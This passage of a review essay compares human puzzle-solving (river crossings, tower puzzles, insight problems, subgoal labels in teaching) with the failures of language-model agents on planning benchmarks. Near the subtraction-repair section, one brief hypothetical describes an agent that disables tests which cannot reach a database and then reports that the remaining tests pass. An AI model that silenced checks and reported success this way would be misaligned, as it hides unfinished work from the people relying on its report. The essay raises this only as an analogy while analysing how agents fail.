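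In their own model, the solver randomly follows one of two strategies. One keeps hobbits and orcs balanced on each bank, and the other takes many travellers over and few back. The program then checks each proposed move and, on about 40% of moves, applies extra checks, one of which rejects any move that sends a full boat back to the start. With a boat for two, both legal moves at the sixth crossing fail this check, so the model tends to be delayed at the same point as people. It predicted an average of 17.3 legal moves for the three-pair puzzle, and 40 students averaged 16.6.

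When Schmalhofer and Polson deleted the extra checks, the predicted number of moves rose to 26.0. They deleted two rules together, one of which keeps hobbits on the far bank once all of them are there, so the increase can't be attributed to either rule alone. But it fits Anderson's view that refusing to go backwards usually helps. This habit may prevent many wasted moves elsewhere, even though it makes one crossing hard.

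Their second experiment also shows how poorly the length of the shortest solution predicts difficulty.

| Puzzle | Fewest crossings | Average legal moves made |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairs, boat for two | 11 | 16.6 |
| Four pairs, boat for three | 9 | 18.9 |
| Five pairs, boat for three | 11 | 28.3 |

The number of detours doesn't explain the differences either, since each of these puzzles has a shortest solution in which two travellers return together exactly once. The main difference between the five-pair puzzle and the three-pair one is that the five-pair puzzle has far more legal choices near the beginning and end, and some of its legal states are dead ends. Detours are better at explaining where people get stuck on a nearly linear route than which puzzle is hardest.

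### Counterintuitive moves in tower tasks

Tower puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because experimenters can choose starting and final positions that require the same number of moves but differ in how many of those moves seem to lead away from the goal. In the Tower of London, the solver rearranges coloured discs or beads on three pegs to match a picture. If the red disc is already on the correct peg but the blue one has to go underneath it, the solver must first take the red one off.

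In 1997, Geoff Ward and Alan Allport used a five-disc version and counted the moves that the best solution needs but that don't put a disc in its final place. They grouped successive moves of this kind into one chunk if the moves took discs to or from the same peg. The number of chunks predicted planning time and errors better than the total number of moves did. These moves are enabling subgoals in the sense used here, but not all of them are detours, because moving a disc from one wrong peg to another doesn't undo any progress.

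Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman (1995) gave the five-disk Tower of Hanoi to 20 patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and to healthy people. The patients did much worse. Goel and Grafman argued that the puzzle requires little planning in the sense of looking ahead, and that the patients had trouble seeing or resolving the conflict when a necessary move led away from the goal. Many psychologists would have interpreted the result as a failure to plan, as Tim Shallice did in 1982 when patients with frontal damage did badly on the first Tower of London.

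Robin Morris and colleagues (1997) tested this more directly by comparing Tower of Hanoi problems with and without a goal-subgoal conflict. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe had particular trouble with the conflict problems. This supports Goel and Grafman's account of where the errors occur but doesn't establish why they occur.

A patient who can't plan and a patient who can't resist the obvious move should make the same errors. When the obvious move is correct, neither needs to look ahead. When it is wrong, the first patient makes it without knowing that it is wrong, while the second makes it despite knowing. Asking for the whole route in advance would help distinguish them, because only the second patient could describe it correctly. Some evidence from healthy people favours the second explanation. Akira Miyake and colleagues (2000) found that among 137 students, performance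 on the Tower of Hanoi was related to performance on tests of inhibition, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

If language model agents resemble human solvers in this respect, their errors should cluster at detours. A stronger prediction is that the number of detours in a task predicts failure better than the number of steps. The human results support the first prediction fairly well, but they support the second only when the tasks are otherwise alike. Under the earlier classification of failures, an agent that never makes a detour has usually considered it and rejected it, so its written reasoning should mention the detour.

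### Step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that a language model reasoning step by step is in effect a hill climber. They call its method a greedy policy, meaning a rule that takes the action with the highest immediate score and ignores what follows. (A different team wrote *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*.)

The test task was to answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links connect people, places and things. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for instance, a solver goes from the film to the director and then to a town. Each question came with a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024.

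Wang and colleagues kept the model and the scores the same and varied only how the solver chose a link. The greedy solver took the link with the highest score. The beam search solver kept several of the highest-scoring partial paths. The lookahead solver tried out continuations of each link before choosing. Accuracy fell as the required path got longer, quickly for the greedy solver and more slowly with lookahead. Beam search helped only a little.

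Wang and colleagues also built traps, links that score well at the first step but lead to a poor part of the graph. The greedy solver and beam search often took them, and lookahead took them much less often. When the researchers forced the first move, all three solvers did equally well after a correct move and failed after a trap.

The equal performance after a correct start suggests that most of lookahead's advantage came from one early decision, much as human errors on the river crossing cluster at particular states. The universal failure after a trap is less informative, because Wang and colleagues designed the traps to lead somewhere bad. A trap also isn't quite a detour, because the correct link has to look less attractive than the trap but doesn't have to look like a step backwards, and no link is a precondition for using another.

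Three propositions make the argument more general:

- Suppose the score prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in some state. One can then build a world in which $a$ leads to nothing and $b$ leads to a reward of $M$. The greedy solver gets zero, however large $M$ is.
- Beam search has the same weakness. For any number $B$ of paths that it keeps, there is a world in which the only good path scores too low at the first step to be among them.
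- In some worlds where every solver that relies only on immediate scores gets zero, a solver that simulates a single step under the true rules gets the best possible result.

These are worst-case results. The first proposition constructs a world in which a given score fails, so it doesn't show how often greedy choices fail in ordinary tasks. The greedy solver would be optimal if the score reflected all of an action's consequences. How much a model's preferences reflect later consequences has to be measured, and it probably differs between an 8-billion-parameter model and the largest ones.

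One step of lookahead is also not always enough. In the river crossing, a solver that judges positions by how many people are across has to look three crossings ahead to see that the correct sixth crossing is better than undoing the fifth. Schmalhofer and Polson's displays gave people one step of lookahead by showing the result of every possible move, but this made no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that lookahead gets worse when rewards come late, and they analyse that case separately.

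Their own method, FLARE, looks further ahead by simulating many possible continuations and spending more effort on the promising ones. It uses the outcomes to choose the next action, carries out that action, and plans again. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter model often outperformed GPT-4o, a much stronger model that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But in the setting Wang and colleagues study, the solver knows the effect of every action and has a signal for judging outcomes. An agent on an unfamiliar computer usually has neither that knowledge nor such a signal.

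The weakest part of the argument is the claim that reasoning *is* greedy choice, because the formal argument simply defines reasoning as a scoring rule. A recent reasoning model can write out several possible futures, compare them and revise its choice before it acts, which is a form of lookahead even if no separate program enforces it. The greedy account fits a model that chooses each step with little reasoning much better than one that works through a whole route first.

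### A long puzzle solved and a short one failed

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. The researchers ran 25 samples at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and used simulators to check every move. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium sizes, but at larger sizes the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, though they were well below the limit.

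In the most relevant result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. It failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, so the length of the solution alone can't explain the failure.

The number of detours can't explain the difference in results either. In the shortest solution to the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, eight moves take a disk off the peg where it has to end up. The river crossing has five detours if every return trip counts, or one if only the return with two travellers counts. The model solved the Tower of Hanoi, which has more detours by either count.

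Shojaee and colleagues also report that the model's river-crossing answers were valid only up to about the fourth move, which in the three-pair puzzle is before the difficult return at the sixth crossing. Their version has actors and agents instead of hobbits and orcs, and an actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Any solution to it also solves the hobbit puzzle, with agents as hobbits and actors as orcs, so it includes the same return. But at the fifth crossing, the solver must also send the agents of the two actors already across, not just any two agents. Keeping track of who belongs with whom may have been harder for the model than going backwards.

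Critics raised several objections to the study. Alex Lawsen wrote a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with the help of an AI model and, as Lawsen later explained, partly as a joke. Lawsen pointed out that the largest Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model can print within its limit. This is true, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, well within the limit.

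The reply's other main objection invalidates part of the data. For more than three pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three, and with six or more pairs that puzzle has no solution, so a model's failure to solve it isn't meaningful. The three-pair puzzle does have a solution, so this objection doesn't affect the contrast with Hanoi.

Familiarity is a better explanation of the contrast. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models had seen few river crossings with more than two pairs during training. The Tower of Hanoi, however, is a standard exercise in programming courses. A solver that knows the pattern for moving the smallest disk doesn't need hill climbing. It can produce all 31 moves, including those that lead away from the goal, without judging whether each one brings the goal nearer.

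Later results support this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests, using only solvable river crossings. Models solved some with more than 100 pairs, though they still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight disks. With a boat for four, the simplest method is to repeatedly take two pairs over and bring one pair back. For 100 pairs, that means 197 crossings, 98 of which bring two travellers back. Models can evidently handle returns that follow a regular pattern, whereas the sixth crossing in the three-pair puzzle is the one exception to a pattern of sending back a single traveller.

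In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They told the model the rule for choosing moves, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would think of a detour, but it shows that a model used this way can get through a very long sequence of moves once it has the rule.

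The block-stacking tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' planning study better test whether newer models will take detours that nobody has pointed out. The Gemini models tend to put every block on the table first, which can mean taking apart blocks that are already stacked correctly. A hill-climbing algorithm that scored its progress by the number of correctly placed blocks would not make these moves.

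## Impasses and insight: what solvers do when no move seems to help

A solver who refuses every step backwards will sometimes run out of steps forwards. Psychologists call this an impasse, a point at which the solver sees no move that seems to help. To put it exactly, let $C(s)$ be the moves that the solver considers in state $s$, usually only some of the possible ones, and let $h$ again be the solver's own estimate of how near a state is to the goal. The solver is at an impasse in $s$ if

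$$h(Result(s, a)) \le h(s) \quad \text{for every } a \in C(s).$$

Both $C$ and $h$ depend on the solver as well as the task, so a solver can be at an impasse even when an easy next step exists. A solver can also be in a hopeless position without being at an impasse, because some moves still seem to help.

Suppose a developer's tests keep failing because the test database is off. A developer who is on the fifth edit to the code and thinks each one has brought the tests closer to passing believes they are making slow progress. A developer with no more edits to try is at an impasse. Giving up differs from both because it is a decision to stop, which people can make while they still have ideas.

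A solver at an impasse can carry on without the blocked step, repeat moves that have already failed, or see the problem differently, which changes $C$ or $h$. The first is the closest human parallel to a skipped subgoal, and the best evidence for it comes from schoolchildren's arithmetic.

### A subtraction with a missing step

Children learning subtraction often make the same mistake whenever a problem has a certain feature. In *Repair Theory* (1980), John Seely Brown and Kurt VanLehn explained many of these mistakes by proposing that the child has learned a procedure with a step missing. In their account, the child follows the procedure until he or she gets stuck, then improvises a simple fix, called a repair, and carries on.

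To work out 305 − 148, a child has to borrow from the tens, because 8 is larger than 5, but the tens digit is 0. The correct method is to borrow from the hundreds first, which turns the 3 into a 2 and the 0 into a 10. The child can then borrow one from the tens, which leaves 9 there and makes the units 15. The columns are now 15 − 8 = 7, 9 − 4 = 5 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is 157. In planning terms, borrowing from the tens has the precondition that the tens digit isn't zero, and borrowing from the hundreds is the enabling subgoal.

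A child who has never learned to refill the zero is stuck at this point. Several repairs are possible.

| Repair | What the child does in the units column | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the blocked step | Adds ten to the 5 without taking it from anywhere | 167 |
| Do the step somewhere else | Takes one from the hundreds and adds ten to the 5 | 67 |
| Go back and avoid borrowing | Takes the 5 from the 8 | 163 |

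None of these three children refills the zero before going on, so they all skip the enabling subgoal in the strict sense. But each borrows from the hundreds without trouble a moment later, to work out 0 − 4 in the tens column. They know how to borrow but don't see that they need to do it earlier.

Brown and VanLehn also assumed that children reject a repair if its result looks wrong, for instance if it leaves a column empty. The repairs they keep therefore produce answers that look normal. Some children switch between these errors from one test to the next, or even within a test, which makes sense if the gap in their knowledge stays the same and only the repair varies. A learned wrong rule would explain a stable error equally well, but it would not explain the switching as easily.

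An agent could make a similar repair. If the tests can't reach the database, it could switch off the tests that need it and report that the rest pass. Its log would then contain an error shortly before the omission, unlike the log of an agent that never ran into the problem.

### Nine dots and four lines

Repair theory assumes that the solver knows something is wrong, but people working on the nine-dot problem often realize this too late. They have to draw four straight lines through all nine dots, arranged in three rows of three, without lifting the pen. The lines must extend beyond the square formed by the dots, and very few people find the solution without help.

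James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle explained the difficulty in 2001 with a theory of progress monitoring. In their theory, people draw each line to cross as many new dots as possible, then check whether that number is at least the average they need from each remaining line. They look for a different kind of move only when a line falls short. The table shows these checks for someone who draws round the edge of the square.

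| Line | Average needed per remaining line | New dots crossed | Dots left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first three lines are all on target, so the solver has no sign of trouble until the last one.

In one experiment, MacGregor and colleagues supplied the first line. Some people got a horizontal line that ran beyond the square, which showed them that lines may leave it. Others got a diagonal that stayed inside. If people keep their next two lines inside the square, they can cross four more dots after the horizontal but only three after the diagonal, so those given the diagonal should realize sooner that staying inside won't work. In the diagonal group, 53% solved the problem, compared with 31% in the horizontal group.

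The same researchers later reported a similar effect with an eight-coin puzzle. The solver has to move two coins so that every coin touches exactly three others, which is possible only by stacking. People thought of stacking more often when the starting layout had no move in two dimensions that seemed to make progress.

### Matchsticks and ruled-out moves

In Stellan Ohlsson's 1992 theory of representational change, an impasse results from how the solver first understands the problem. That understanding brings some moves to mind and excludes others, and the solver gets stuck if the solution requires an excluded move. The solver can resolve the impasse by noticing something overlooked, interpreting part of the problem differently, or dropping a restriction that the problem never imposed.

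Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues tested the theory in 1999 using false equations written in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Solvers had to make each equation true by moving one stick.

| False equation | Solution | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | The place of a separate stick |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | The X, which has to come apart |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | The plus sign |
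| III = III + III | III = III = III | The plus sign, which becomes a second equals sign |

People know from arithmetic that numbers vary from problem to problem, but they tend to take the signs as given. They also see an X as one symbol rather than two sticks. The theory therefore predicts that problems solved by changing a number are easiest and that those that require splitting an X are very hard, and Knoblich and colleagues found this.

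In 2005, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues gave such problems to patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobes. The patients solved 82% of the hardest type, while healthy people solved 43%. Frontal damage tends to make detours harder, so trouble with detours and trouble with ruled-out moves probably have different causes.

In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) asked 189 people to think aloud while working on five matchstick problems, with four minutes for each. Solve rates again varied greatly by type, from 80.7% for the easiest to 19.2% for equations that need a second equals sign. One group got five problems of the same type, and their estimated chance of success rose from 32% on the first to 75% on the fifth. For the other group, who got five different types, it stayed between 32% and 39%.

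People proposed about two fewer distinct moves on the first problem they solved than on the ones they had failed before it. Nasvytis and Fan interpret this as a narrower search once the solver sees the problem in the right way. Part of the drop may be due to time, because failed problems always ran for the full four minutes and solved ones ended sooner. People also spoke for less of the time on the problems they failed, which is consistent with running out of ideas. They rarely put the new understanding into words. Even after a first success in the same-type group, only 2.1% of their remarks named the type of problem or compared it with an earlier one.

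In the progress monitoring theory, a problem's difficulty depends on how long wrong moves keep looking right, while in the representational change theory it depends on how firmly the solver holds a mistaken assumption. Progress monitoring can't explain why a plus sign is harder to alter than a numeral in a matchstick problem, since the problem takes a single move and there is no running total to monitor. But if the main obstacle in the nine-dot problem were the assumption that lines must stay inside the square, seeing a line leave the square should have helped more than seeing the diagonal did.

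In 2003, Gary Jones compared the two theories using a game in which the player has to get a taxi out of a crowded car park by moving the other cars. The insight is that the taxi itself has to move before its way out is clear. The results gave some support to both theories but more to representational change.

### From ruled-out moves to unknown prerequisites

Insight research mostly concerns moves that the solver could make at once but has ruled out. Anyone working on the nine-dot problem, for example, knows how to draw a longer line. A developer who doesn't know that the tests need a database is missing a fact rather than holding a mistaken assumption. Ohlsson's theory covers this case if the fact is available but overlooked, such as in an error message. It does not explain how a solver would obtain a fact that is neither in view nor in memory.

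The importance of noticing an impasse does carry over to prerequisites. A solver that notices one will probably find the missing step or work around it, while a solver that doesn't will probably keep making moves that seem to bring progress. Agents will therefore probably skip prerequisites most often when other work keeps producing encouraging results, and least often when the missing step causes an obvious failure. A prompt to stop and reconsider should also reduce skipping.

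### Habits and riddles

Psychologists have long known that a method that worked before can keep people from seeing a better one, an effect they call a mental set. The evidence for it in language models is thin. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the shortcut is to add 5 and 9. In some runs, they first showed the models similar sums that have no shortcut.

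Seeing the earlier sums first did not make GPT-4o worse at the shortcut problems. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved four out of six either way. Haq and colleagues attribute the length of the models' solutions to a mental set, but models that reasoned step by step took three steps in every condition, so the earlier sums can't have caused it. With six problems per condition, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

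*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) tested models on puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 words into four groups and some words seem at first to fit the wrong group. GPT-4 did much worse than the contestants, and showing it more solved examples did not help. However, the contestants are experts, and the model dates from March 2023.

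Japanese children's riddles are closer to insight problems, because solving them depends on puns, other ways of reading a number, or taking a written character apart. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, compared 126 people with 38 models on 120 riddles. People averaged 52.9%, reasoning models 17.6% and other models 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was an exception, scoring within the margin of error of the human average. That average is a poor guide to how a typical person did, because the most common scores were 0 and 20 out of 20.

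Some of the models' failures were not impasses, because the model had already thought of the correct answer but gave a different one. Mizumoto and colleagues searched the written reasoning of four models and found that the correct answer had appeared before the wrong final answer in 5% to 39% of the failures, depending on the model. A few of these may be coincidences, since the search looked only for the exact words. An agent that considers starting the database and decides against it fails in a similar way.

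### Changing course in the middle of an answer

Reasoning models sometimes write something like "wait, let's re-evaluate" and switch to another method, which looks like a person having an insight. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million pieces of written reasoning to see whether such changes improve the answer. Most came from small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, working on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues or a sliding-car puzzle much like Jones's car park. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each piece contained a real change of approach, and about 6% did.

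The smallest model was right 2.6% of the time when it changed course and 16.4% of the time when it didn't. The model changed course most often on the car puzzles, which it almost never solved either way, so these combined figures exaggerate the difference, and separate results for each type of puzzle are more informative.

| Task (smallest model) | Right after a change of course | Right without one |
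|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Car puzzles | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The advantage on crosswords was no longer statistically reliable once the analysis allowed for differences between clues. The disadvantage in mathematics shrank but remained. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that changes of course are a sign of instability and not a way of correcting errors. The mathematics results don't quite establish that, because a model may change course mainly when its first attempt is going badly. The change could then help and still leave the answer worse than average.

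Their second experiment avoids this difficulty. After the smallest model answered, the researchers asked it again and added a line telling it to reconsider. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 right ones to wrong, and it gained most on the problems where it had been least certain. Accuracy on the other two tasks hardly changed. The second attempt also gave the model more room to reason, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the result fits the prediction, since the model could often improve its answer but seldom tried to without a prompt.

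### When the wrong moves keep paying

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three search tasks that share the main feature of the nine-dot problem, which is that the wrong moves look good for a while. In one task, the model explores a tree in which every node has a hidden reward, and the model is scored on the best reward it finds. It can look only at nodes next to those it has already seen. Some branches have good rewards at the start but then level off, while others start low and climb steadily to the highest rewards.

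With 48 looks, GPT-5 found 63% of the best possible reward on average. A few lines of code that chose nodes at random, favoring those below a high reward, found 96%. The researchers knew where the traps were when they chose its settings, so the comparison is a little unfair to the models. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, but more may not have helped, because the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 64% with minimal reasoning and 54% with medium reasoning.

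JafariRaviz and colleagues then divided the same 48 looks among four independent runs and kept the best result, which raised GPT-5's score on the tree to 94%. A single run could have looked at all the same nodes, so the split helped only by stopping the model from using all its looks on the first branch it entered. On the other two tasks, GPT-5 gained little or nothing from four runs.

Another remedy was to periodically replace the history with a summary that listed the unexplored regions and included the question of whether the search was stuck. Six such summaries raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 33% to 62% on a task of finding the highest point of a hidden curve. As in the mathematics experiment, the model did better when something outside it raised the possibility of an impasse.

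*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks with hidden rules. In the simplest, the agent has to turn on every light in a network, but one switch can affect several lights, and some switches work only when other lights are in the right state. People succeeded in 82% of attempts and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, in 44%. When the leading models were told the rules, they succeeded almost every time. This agrees with the results on written preconditions, which the best models usually respect.

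The gap varied by task. People succeeded in 78% of attempts at installing compatible software packages, and Gemini in 66%. Gemini did slightly better at running a power grid, succeeding in 30% of attempts compared with 25% for people.

Xu and colleagues read through 47 of Gemini's failed runs and classified what went wrong, sometimes with more than one label per run.

| Failure | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
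| Settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives | 38 |
| Gathered useful information but didn't use it later | 27 |
| Kept repeating invalid actions | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

The 38 runs look like unnoticed impasses, in which the agent had something to do and kept doing it. They aren't necessarily cases of skipping, because an agent can settle on a poor strategy because it misunderstands the rules, without leaving out any prerequisite. The 13 runs count against part of the prediction. The agent retried an action after feedback had marked the action invalid, and such feedback is about as clear a sign of a blocked step as an agent can get.

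### Games without instructions

The best test of whether models can find prerequisites for themselves is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and what has to happen first. Chollet (2026) introduced the games and reported that people can solve all of them and that the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. A score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than a typical person needs on a first try.

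The newest models are now at or near the top of this scale. *Results*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November 2026. Smaller models are still far behind, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

The models improved, but a large part of the rise in scores came from keeping their earlier reasoning available to them. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company's own software kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the same model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading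 model had got past the first.

The difference persists in newer models. Faisal (2026) gives two scores for some of them in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize gives two for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Reasoning carried over between moves | Only the model's own notes carried over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

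Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with notes alone, at 81.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting when its reasoning was carried over, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These results also suggest that some of Gemini's failures in the light-switch and power-grid tasks may have come from the software rather than the model. Xu and colleagues kept the agent's actions and their results in its history, but not its earlier reasoning. An agent that can't see why it tried something may well fail to use what it learned, or try the same thing again.

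GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Once the leading models figure out how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. This resembles the matchstick results, in which people who had solved one problem solved most later ones of the same type.

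A method from July connects more directly with noticing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far and use it to plan. When a prediction fails, it shows the model that its idea of the game is wrong, even if its moves seem to be going well. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without further training. Part of the increase came from a rule that gave the model a second run at its weaker games and kept the better score.

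The newest models can discover prerequisites they haven't been told about, at least in small games that respond the same way every time. But a level of ARC-AGI-3 doesn't end until the player has met all its conditions, so a player who has missed one can see that the level isn't over. In most programming and office work, the agent decides when the task is finished, so an agent that has skipped a step can hand in the result without reaching an impasse.

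## How solvers learn which subgoals a task has

If nothing in a task reveals that a step is missing, the solver has to know about the step in advance. People get much of this knowledge from worked examples, which are problems shown with full solutions. But a student can memorise a solution line by line without learning what each group of lines is for, and then fail on a new problem that needs different lines.

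Georgia Tech's *Easy as 1, 2, 3! Really?* (2018) gives an illustration by the learning researcher Lauren Margulieux, which uses two equations:

$$2x - 4 = 4x + 8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6x - 15 = \frac{3x}{4} + 2x$$

Solving either one means isolating the variable and simplifying. But the second has a fraction and a third term containing $x$, so the individual steps differ. Someone who has memorised only the solution to the first will probably not solve the second.

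Researchers in this field use "subgoal" to mean the purpose that a group of steps serves, which is broader than an enabling subgoal. A student who lacks a subgoal in this sense may leave something out, but often the student instead uses steps learned on earlier problems where they no longer fit.

### Labels on a statistics example

The psychologist Richard Catrambone studied this problem through the 1990s and proposed an explanation in *The Subgoal Learning Model* (1998). Students read worked examples that used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability that an event occurs a given number of times when the average is known. The solver first had to find the average by dividing a total by the number of people.

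In a problem of the same kind with small numbers, six lawyers own one briefcase each, three own two and one owns three. Together they own 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 15 briefcases, so the average for the ten lawyers is 1.5. Putting 1.5 into the formula gives a probability of about 0.25 that a randomly chosen lawyer owns exactly two.

The new problems also needed a total, but the solver had to find it in another way.

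| Problem | How to find the total |
|---|---|
| Six lawyers own one briefcase, three own two, one owns three | Multiply, then add: 15 |
| Four children find 3, 1, 4 and 2 shells | Add: 10 |
| Eight actors made 20 adverts between them | Read it off: 20 |

A student who has learned "find the total" can solve both the second and third problems, but one who has learned "multiply each number by how often it occurs, then add" has nothing to multiply in the second and nothing to calculate in the third.

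Some students saw examples in which a label, such as "total number of briefcases", marked the steps that produce a total. They solved more new problems than students who saw the same steps without a label. When students talked aloud, those who had seen labels were more likely to mention finding a total.

A label with almost no meaning, such as a single Greek letter, could also help students learn a subgoal. In Catrambone's explanation, the label shows students that certain steps belong together, and they then try to work out why. The reason they find becomes the subgoal. Such a label should therefore help only students who know enough to work out the reason.

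### Labels in programming courses

Margulieux, Catrambone and Mark Guzdial later added labels to lessons in App Inventor, a tool for building phone apps from ready-made blocks of code. Students who saw the labels did better both on tasks like those in the lesson and on new ones. In a later experiment with schoolteachers learning online, the effects were similar in size or perhaps larger.

Not every experiment found better transfer. In one, 138 undergraduates watched two videos about making an app. Labels in the written-style instructions helped students outline the procedure if they had seen the worked example first, but how the researchers arranged the material did not affect how well students solved new problems.

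The largest classroom test came in 2020, when Margulieux, Briana Morrison and Adrienne Decker followed 265 students through a full term of introductory programming. About half studied labelled examples throughout. These students did better on quizzes given within a week of learning each new procedure. Their average exam scores were not reliably higher, but they varied less, and fewer of these students failed or dropped the course.

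The labels seem to have helped most while a procedure was new, and they helped the students most likely to struggle. By the exams, many students without labels may have worked out the subgoals through practice. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Subgoal Labels* (2026), a guide for teachers, cites the study and suggests using generative AI to write the labels.

### When searching gets in the way of learning

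John Sweller argued in 1988 that solving problems by means-ends analysis can hinder learning. Keeping track of unfinished subgoals and the differences between the current state and the goal leaves the solver little capacity to notice what kind of problem it is. The solver can therefore reach the answer to a practice problem and learn almost nothing from it.

Sweller supported the argument with a computer model and an experiment. In his earlier work with colleagues, students learned more from geometry and physics problems when told to calculate whatever they could than when asked for one particular quantity. Without a specific goal, they had no difference to reduce and could attend to how each step followed from the last.

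But people sometimes discover subgoals by practising. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon published a study of one person who solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi four times in about an hour and a half, without instruction. At first she searched for moves and avoided undoing the ones she had just made. Later she set subgoals for individual disks, and by the end she was treating a small stack of disks as a single unit.

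In 1991, Kurt VanLehn analyzed the same recording line by line and found eleven points where she learned something about how to solve the puzzle. At these points she stopped making moves and thought about her strategy. This fits Sweller's argument, because she learned when she set the search aside. VanLehn also found that some of these points did not follow an impasse, so a solver can look for a better set of subgoals without being stuck.

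### Why a bottleneck makes a good subgoal

Labels show a student which subgoals someone else has found useful. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) uses the effort of planning to explain which subgoals people would choose for themselves. (The Corrêa of the study of planning tasks is a different researcher.) In the paper's example, someone who wants to walk from work to the post office may first head for a familiar café along the way. That route may not be the shortest, but it's easier to work out.

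A small map shows what such a subgoal can save.

```
    B       E
  /   \   /   \
A       D       G
  \   /   \   /
    C       F
```

Suppose a traveller has to get from A to G, which takes four moves. A planner that listed every sequence of four moves from A would have 24 to check. If it first planned a route to D and then one from D to G, it would have only 4 + 8 = 12 to check. The reduction is greater for longer routes. With three choices at each of six steps, there are 729 sequences, but the planner has to check only 27 + 27 = 54 if it splits the route in the middle.

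D is also useful for many other journeys. All nine between the left side (A, B, C) and the right side (E, F, G) must pass through it, so making it a subgoal never lengthens them. B would be a worse choice, because going from C to G by way of B takes five moves instead of three.

A state like D is a bottleneck. It is also a landmark for a journey from left to right, because the walker can't bypass it as they could the café.

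Correa and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measure. Let $|\pi|$ be the length of a plan $\pi$ and $t$ the time spent searching for it. The value of planning from state $s$ to subgoal $z$ is

$$R(s,z) = -E\left[\,|\pi| + t\,\right],$$

where $E$ is the average over the plans that the search might produce. The solver strings subgoals together to make the total as high as possible. If $V_Z(s_0,g)$ is the best total for getting from start $s_0$ to goal $g$ with a set $Z$ of possible subgoals, then the value of the whole set is

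$$V(Z) = \sum_{s_0,\,g} p(s_0,g)\, V_Z(s_0,g),$$

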